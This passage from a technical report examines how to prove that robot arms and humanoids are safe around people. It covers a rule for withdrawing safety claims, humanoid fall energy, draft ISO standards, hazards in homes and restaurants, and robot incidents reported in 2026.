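If the arm brakes and nobody gets hurt, it is hard to tell whether the intervention was necessary. The team can replay the recorded hand movement in a simulation in which the arm carries on as planned. Salako and Muhammad describe the same approach for cars and caution that the answer depends on the simulation. At the bench, the replay could be wrong because the assembler might have pulled the hand back if the arm had kept moving.

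Breaches alone are too rare to confirm or refute the claim, so the rule below also uses more frequent events. This rule is a proposal for the bench arm, and no standard prescribes it.

After any breach, the arm stays locked until somebody has found the cause. The employer withdraws the claim for all arms of the same version if any of these things happens:

1. The first breach occurs within 5,100 hours of shared operation across those arms, the second within 35,500 or the third within 81,800. At the claimed rate, each of these has a 5% chance.
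2. Field data push the calculated risk, including hardware failures, above ten breaches per million hours.
3. Somebody discovers an exit that the monitors missed, or a harm that the specification leaves out, and the team can't show within a day that the risk figure already allows for it.
4. Somebody makes a change that voids evidence and runs the arm before replacing it.
5. The log has gaps that could hide a breach.

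The team should recalculate the risk whenever an observed rate exceeds the limit used in the original calculation, for instance if more than nine of 30,000 reaches are faster than 2.0 metres per second. This rule will sometimes lead the team to withdraw a valid claim, but they will lose only production time.

One named person needs the authority to withdraw the claim without asking the production manager, and must receive the data immediately. After the San Francisco collision, the full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify employees until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials, yet nobody explained it in the first meetings with the main regulators. Cruise says California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because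 of this omission. The investigators found no proof of intent to mislead. They concluded that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging, even though poor internet connections probably kept some officials from watching it properly.

After the team withdraws the claim, the arm can work behind a fence while they look for the cause. To restore the claim, the team has to correct the fault, replace the evidence that the correction voids and recalculate the risk. The breach stays in the record, even if the new software version starts its count at zero.

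## Applying the method to humanoids, homes and public places

Much of the method still works for humanoids, homes and public places, because the safety claim still needs a harm, a rate and a confidence level. The steps that fail are the safe stop, the operating conditions and the list of harms. Braking can make the bench arm harmless, but a humanoid on two legs may fall over if its motors stop. The employer decides who comes near the bench arm, while nobody controls who walks through a family kitchen.

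### A robot without a safe stop

The induction behind SARA shield relies on the arm being safe once it stops. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone. Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds, or about 90 kilograms, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns in the report that such a robot "can fall over and crush you".

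Suppose a 90-kilogram robot, 1.7 metres tall, topples over without bending, pivoting at its feet. The fall releases about 750 joules, roughly 1,500 times the energy limit for a blunt blow to the hand, and the robot's head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even 1% is 15 times the limit.

The robot takes about 1.2 seconds to fall from a tilt of 5 degrees. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time. The robot is certain to miss everyone only if the area within about 3.7 metres of it is empty when the power fails, compared with 1.25 metres for the bench arm.

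The proof therefore needs a different safe state. Engineers could count standing upright under power as safe, but then balancing becomes a safety function with its own PFH_D, and that figure wouldn't cover mistakes in the balancing software. They could also end every plan in a posture that is stable without power, such as kneeling. The robot needs power for the second or two it takes to kneel, so kneeling helps if a camera fails but not if the battery dies. The envelope would also have to check that no toddler or dog is where the knees will land.

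Makers have other designs, but so far the only evidence for them is the makers' own statements. The German company Neura Robotics builds a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). The company's founder, David Reger, says that after a fault the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would help a lot if it works, because a robot that folded up within 0.6 metres of its feet in half a second would need only about 1.4 metres of clear space. But Reger's example of a fault is a knee joint that stops responding, and a knee that jams straight can't fold.

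Dexmate, a company in California, avoids legs altogether and puts the battery and electronics into a wheeled base. "It will not fall," says its co-founder Yuzhe Qin. This is easier to believe, but it also depends on conditions. A wheeled robot tips forward if it brakes harder than

a = g × b / h

g is the acceleration due to gravity, b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front edge of the base, and h is the height of the centre of mass. If b and h are both 0.3 metres, the robot tips only if it decelerates faster than 9.8 metres per second squared, which is more than most wheels can achieve. If the robot weighs 100 kilograms and holds a 20-kilogram box 1.8 metres above the floor and 0.6 metres in front of its centre, the limit drops to 3.6 metres per second squared, which an emergency stop could exceed. The operating conditions would have to limit the load, the slope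 of the floor and the braking.

According to Amit Goel, Nvidia's safety system interprets sensor data about hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue otherwise. This can correct a mistake by the task controller, but it cannot keep a robot standing if the battery fails. If the safety and task functions share a chip, a single fault could also disable both, as with the shared computer in the nuclear inspection robot.

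### Standards still in draft

No published ISO standard covers balancing robots in industry. In its proposal for such a standard, ISO explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the service-robot standard ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged robots and self-balancing wheeled ones. ZDNet Korea quotes Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, as saying that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is.

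ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They aim to publish around May 2028, which Franklin calls fast for a standard. By June 2026, the committee was reviewing a first draft. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel project to adopt the ISO standard as a European standard.

The draft applies only where the public has no access or restricted access, and it excludes robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control. The committee has yet to develop the planned second part, which will cover installing the robots in a particular workplace. A manufacturer could therefore meet the first part in 2028 while its customers still had no matching standard for installation, the stage at which they would set the operating conditions.

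ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for homes, shops and restaurants. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a second edition that will replace the 2014 edition. The new edition bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval in June 2026. News coverage up to December 2026 does not report that ISO has published either standard.

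China is preparing its own rules. In August 2026 it invited public comment on a draft plan for national humanoid standards, including methods for testing and grading the robots, according to Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026). In December, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard. As Global Times describes it, the proposal deals mainly with privacy, accountability and emotional dependence, and doesn't mention falls or contact forces. It would give every robot a tamper-proof identifier, which could help investigators link an accident to a specific machine and its history.

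*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that the standards lag behind the technology. Until the standards catch up, makers have to rely largely on their own evidence to show that a balancing robot is safe.

### Homes and public places

A home removes most of the restrictions that made the bench arm's proof useful.

| What the bench proof relied on | A family home | A restaurant |
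|---|---|---|
| One trained adult of known size | Children, pets, frail relatives, guests | Anyone who walks in |
| Hands no faster than 2.0 m/s, nobody running | Children run, fall and grab | Staff hurry, and children run |
| A fixed map of surfaces that could trap someone | Chairs, doors, drawers and toys move all day | Fixed counters, but movable chairs and prams |
| Listed tools and parts | Whatever is in the cupboards | Mostly the restaurant's own dishes and trays |
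| A survey before use | Thousands of different homes | One survey per restaurant |

Few conditions in a home would pass the vetting tests, because a family can't enforce or monitor them. Enforcing and monitoring are easier in a restaurant, which has a manager, a fixed layout and staff who can learn a procedure, all of which a busy street lacks.

The numbers in the proof also don't hold for children. The grippers in the factory trial by Kim and colleagues worked below most adults' heads, but at about the height of a five-year-old's face. Under the 0.11-joule limit for the face, the bench arm could move at only 0.23 metres per second, and even that energy limit comes from data on adults. If a child runs toward the arm at 3 metres per second, the protective separation distance is 1.65 metres, so in a small kitchen the arm would stop whenever a child was in the room.

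An arm that stops so often is of little use. *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning* (Kehler, 2025) gives the example of a professional kitchen, where an overcautious robot may stall and block the work.

Kehler also explains why clutter is a problem for a family of fast planning methods that come with proofs. Some of them assume "star-shaped" obstacles, which have at least one interior point that can be joined to every other point of the obstacle by a straight line that stays inside it. Unlike a ball, a chair doesn't meet this condition, so the software has to replace it with a larger, simpler shape, which may close the gap the robot needs to pass through. The robot can then remain safe but never reach its goal.

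In his remedy, software simulates many nearby starting positions while the robot moves, and uses conformal prediction to estimate which of them the robot will reach its goal from. It then adjusts the robot's planner to keep the robot among those positions. In simulation, this made a ground robot and a mobile robot with an arm more reliable. The method helps a robot that is stuck behind a chair, but it can't correct a map that omits the chair.

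Testing is also harder, because hours of testing in one home are weak evidence about the next. If a team tries a robot in 30 randomly chosen homes and finds no dangerous layout, up to 9.5% of all homes could still have one (at 95% confidence), however long the robot spent in each.

### Harms that no contact limit covers

Suppose someone asks a home robot to warm up some soup, and the robot microwaves it in a metal bowl. The metal may spark and start a fire. Every check on speed, force and distance passed because the arm moved slowly and nobody was near it. The shield predicts where things will be over the next fraction of a second, but this harm comes a minute later and depends on what the bowl is made of.

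Stopping doesn't help either, because the bowl keeps heating while the robot stands still in front of the running oven. The safe response is to switch the oven off.

Engineers can forbid a robot to put metal in the microwave, but the robot then has to recognise metal, even under enamel or in a thin gold rim. Suppose 100,000 robots each heat three dishes a day, one in 100 of the dishes they pick up is metal, and the camera misses one metal dish in 1,000. Three metal dishes would then go into microwaves every day, though not all of them would cause a fire. Even to show a miss rate that low, the team would have to test 3,000 different metal dishes without a miss.

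Homes contain many of these hazards, such as bleach next to an acidic cleaner or an open gate at the top of the stairs. A list of forbidden actions will always be incomplete, so a list of permitted actions works better, which is also why the bench arm handles only listed parts. For example, the maker could supply marked dishes and let the robot put only those in the oven. The software could check the mark reliably, but the owner would lose some convenience.

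A robot can do harm without touching anyone or anything. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* reports that a robot in Macau frightened an elderly woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, says no one was injured in what appears to be the same episode. Anyone making a safety claim for public places has to state whether fright counts as harm.

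### What happened in public in 2026

In March 2026, a dancing humanoid in a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, hit a table and sent chopsticks and condiments flying. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the chain said the robot had come closer to the table at a guest's request, "which is not its typical operating setting". HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc* reports that the movements were pre-programmed and that the company denied the robot had malfunctioned.

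Three employees had to drag the robot away by a strap while it kept moving. Joanna Stern, a technology analyst at NBC News, said that such a robot should have an emergency stop but that the staff didn't seem to know how to use it. Jacobs writes that one employee was apparently looking for the controls in a phone app. If the company's account is right, the robot left its operational design domain (ODD) at a customer's request, and neither the robot nor the staff had a response ready.

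Robots hit children at two performances in China. On 21 March, a robot inside a cordoned area in Shaanxi struck a boy in the face with its arm. In June, a Unitree G1 at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. He was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that the staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

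The cause of the kick is unclear, and Unitree hadn't commented publicly, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China*. Some social media users guessed that the robot had misjudged its spin. The reports do establish that the robots were performing set routines and that the children stood within reach. No learned decision is needed to explain either blow. If a robot can drift 1 metre during its routine and kick 0.7 metres, and a child can lean in by 0.5 metres, the cordon has to be at least 2.2 metres from the robot's starting point.

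Both robots also carried on with their routines after hitting a child. The bench arm would stay still after unexpected contact, but a robot spinning on one leg can't do that without falling. Its designers would have to leave such movements out of any routine near people, or keep people far enough away.

Lying on the floor is a safe state for a robot only if its motors also stop. NDTV reports that in May, a robot tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang and kept throwing kicks at the performers around it. New models still fall in front of audiences. In October, Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed flip, one day after its unveiling, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

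Nobody can calculate an injury rate from these videos, because people share the dramatic ones and don't record the uneventful hours. The makers' statement to the Journal that they know of no serious injury has the same weakness. Buyers bought about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). If each had spent 100 hours near people without a serious injury, the true rate could still be about four per million hours, or 43 per million if each had spent only ten hours.

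### Start narrow, or accept a statistical claim?

Companies could start with narrow, supervised uses and widen them as the evidence grows. Or they could let robots work wherever people want them and rely on a statistical claim about the average injury rate.

The federation says most uses of humanoids are still specialised and many need a person to operate the robot remotely. Agility's Digit moves crates in warehouses, a Figure robot spent 11 months in a BMW plant, and Boston Dynamics is training its Atlas on real production tasks at a Hyundai factory, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026). These deployments show that humanoids can do useful work under restrictions, but a caged robot, like Agility's at the auto-parts factory, provides almost no evidence about how people behave beside it.

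Running robots behind a barrier provides evidence about falls without putting anyone at risk. Suppose ten robots work behind a barrier for 3,000 hours each and fall six times in total. The 95% upper limit is then about four falls per 10,000 hours. If every fall with somebody in range counts as harm, and the claim allows one harm per 100,000 hours, people may be in range for at most 2.5% of the time, or 1.5 minutes per hour. The employer could allow short visits by trained staff and extend them as falls become rarer. This calculation assumes that robots fall no more often when people are around. The team would have to check this, since people can bump into the robots.

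The main objection to starting with a narrow use is that a humanoid that does only one job behind a barrier competes with cheaper machines. The federation names the lack of a strong business case as one of the obstacles, particularly in industry. Hyundai nevertheless plans to put more than 25,000 Atlas robots into its own and Kia's factories by 2028.

The best argument for a statistical claim is that a large fleet collects data quickly. If 100,000 home robots each spent two hours a day near people, they would accumulate 30 million hours in 150 days. If no one were seriously injured in that time, the makers could claim with 95% confidence a rate of at most one serious injury per 10 million hours. But if the true rate were one per 100,000 hours, the fleet would seriously injure an average of two people a day during the test. The software would also have to stay unchanged for five months, and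 the calculation treats hours in the same home as independent, which they aren't.

Public demonstrations can't replace such data. The Standard's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* reports that a humanoid called Futurist walked along New York's crowded Fifth Avenue in December 2026 without bumping into anyone. Its maker is pitching it first as a helper for parents and says it has sold about a dozen full-size robots. Even if Futurist passed 1,000 pedestrians, the walk would show only that it hits at most about three in every 1,000.

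In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months. He cited Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thought humanoids were about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from failures. Cass has a commercial interest in saying so, but the public evidence gives little reason to think he is wrong.

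For heavy or balancing robots, starting in a narrow domain is the better choice. A statistical claim over an open domain is easier to accept when the worst likely outcome is minor, as with robot vacuum cleaners, Kehler's example of low-risk contact. Makers who want to enter homes should therefore reduce the possible harm first. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots with arms, says his machines move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. That helps, but mass also matters, since a 100-kilogram robot at walking speed has about 100 joules of kinetic energy.

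A sensible first job for a home humanoid might be loading the dishwasher in a closed kitchen while the family is out. Nobody is there for it to hit or fall on. The remaining risks are mostly fire, flooding and broken glass, which the maker can test for in a mock kitchen without endangering anyone.
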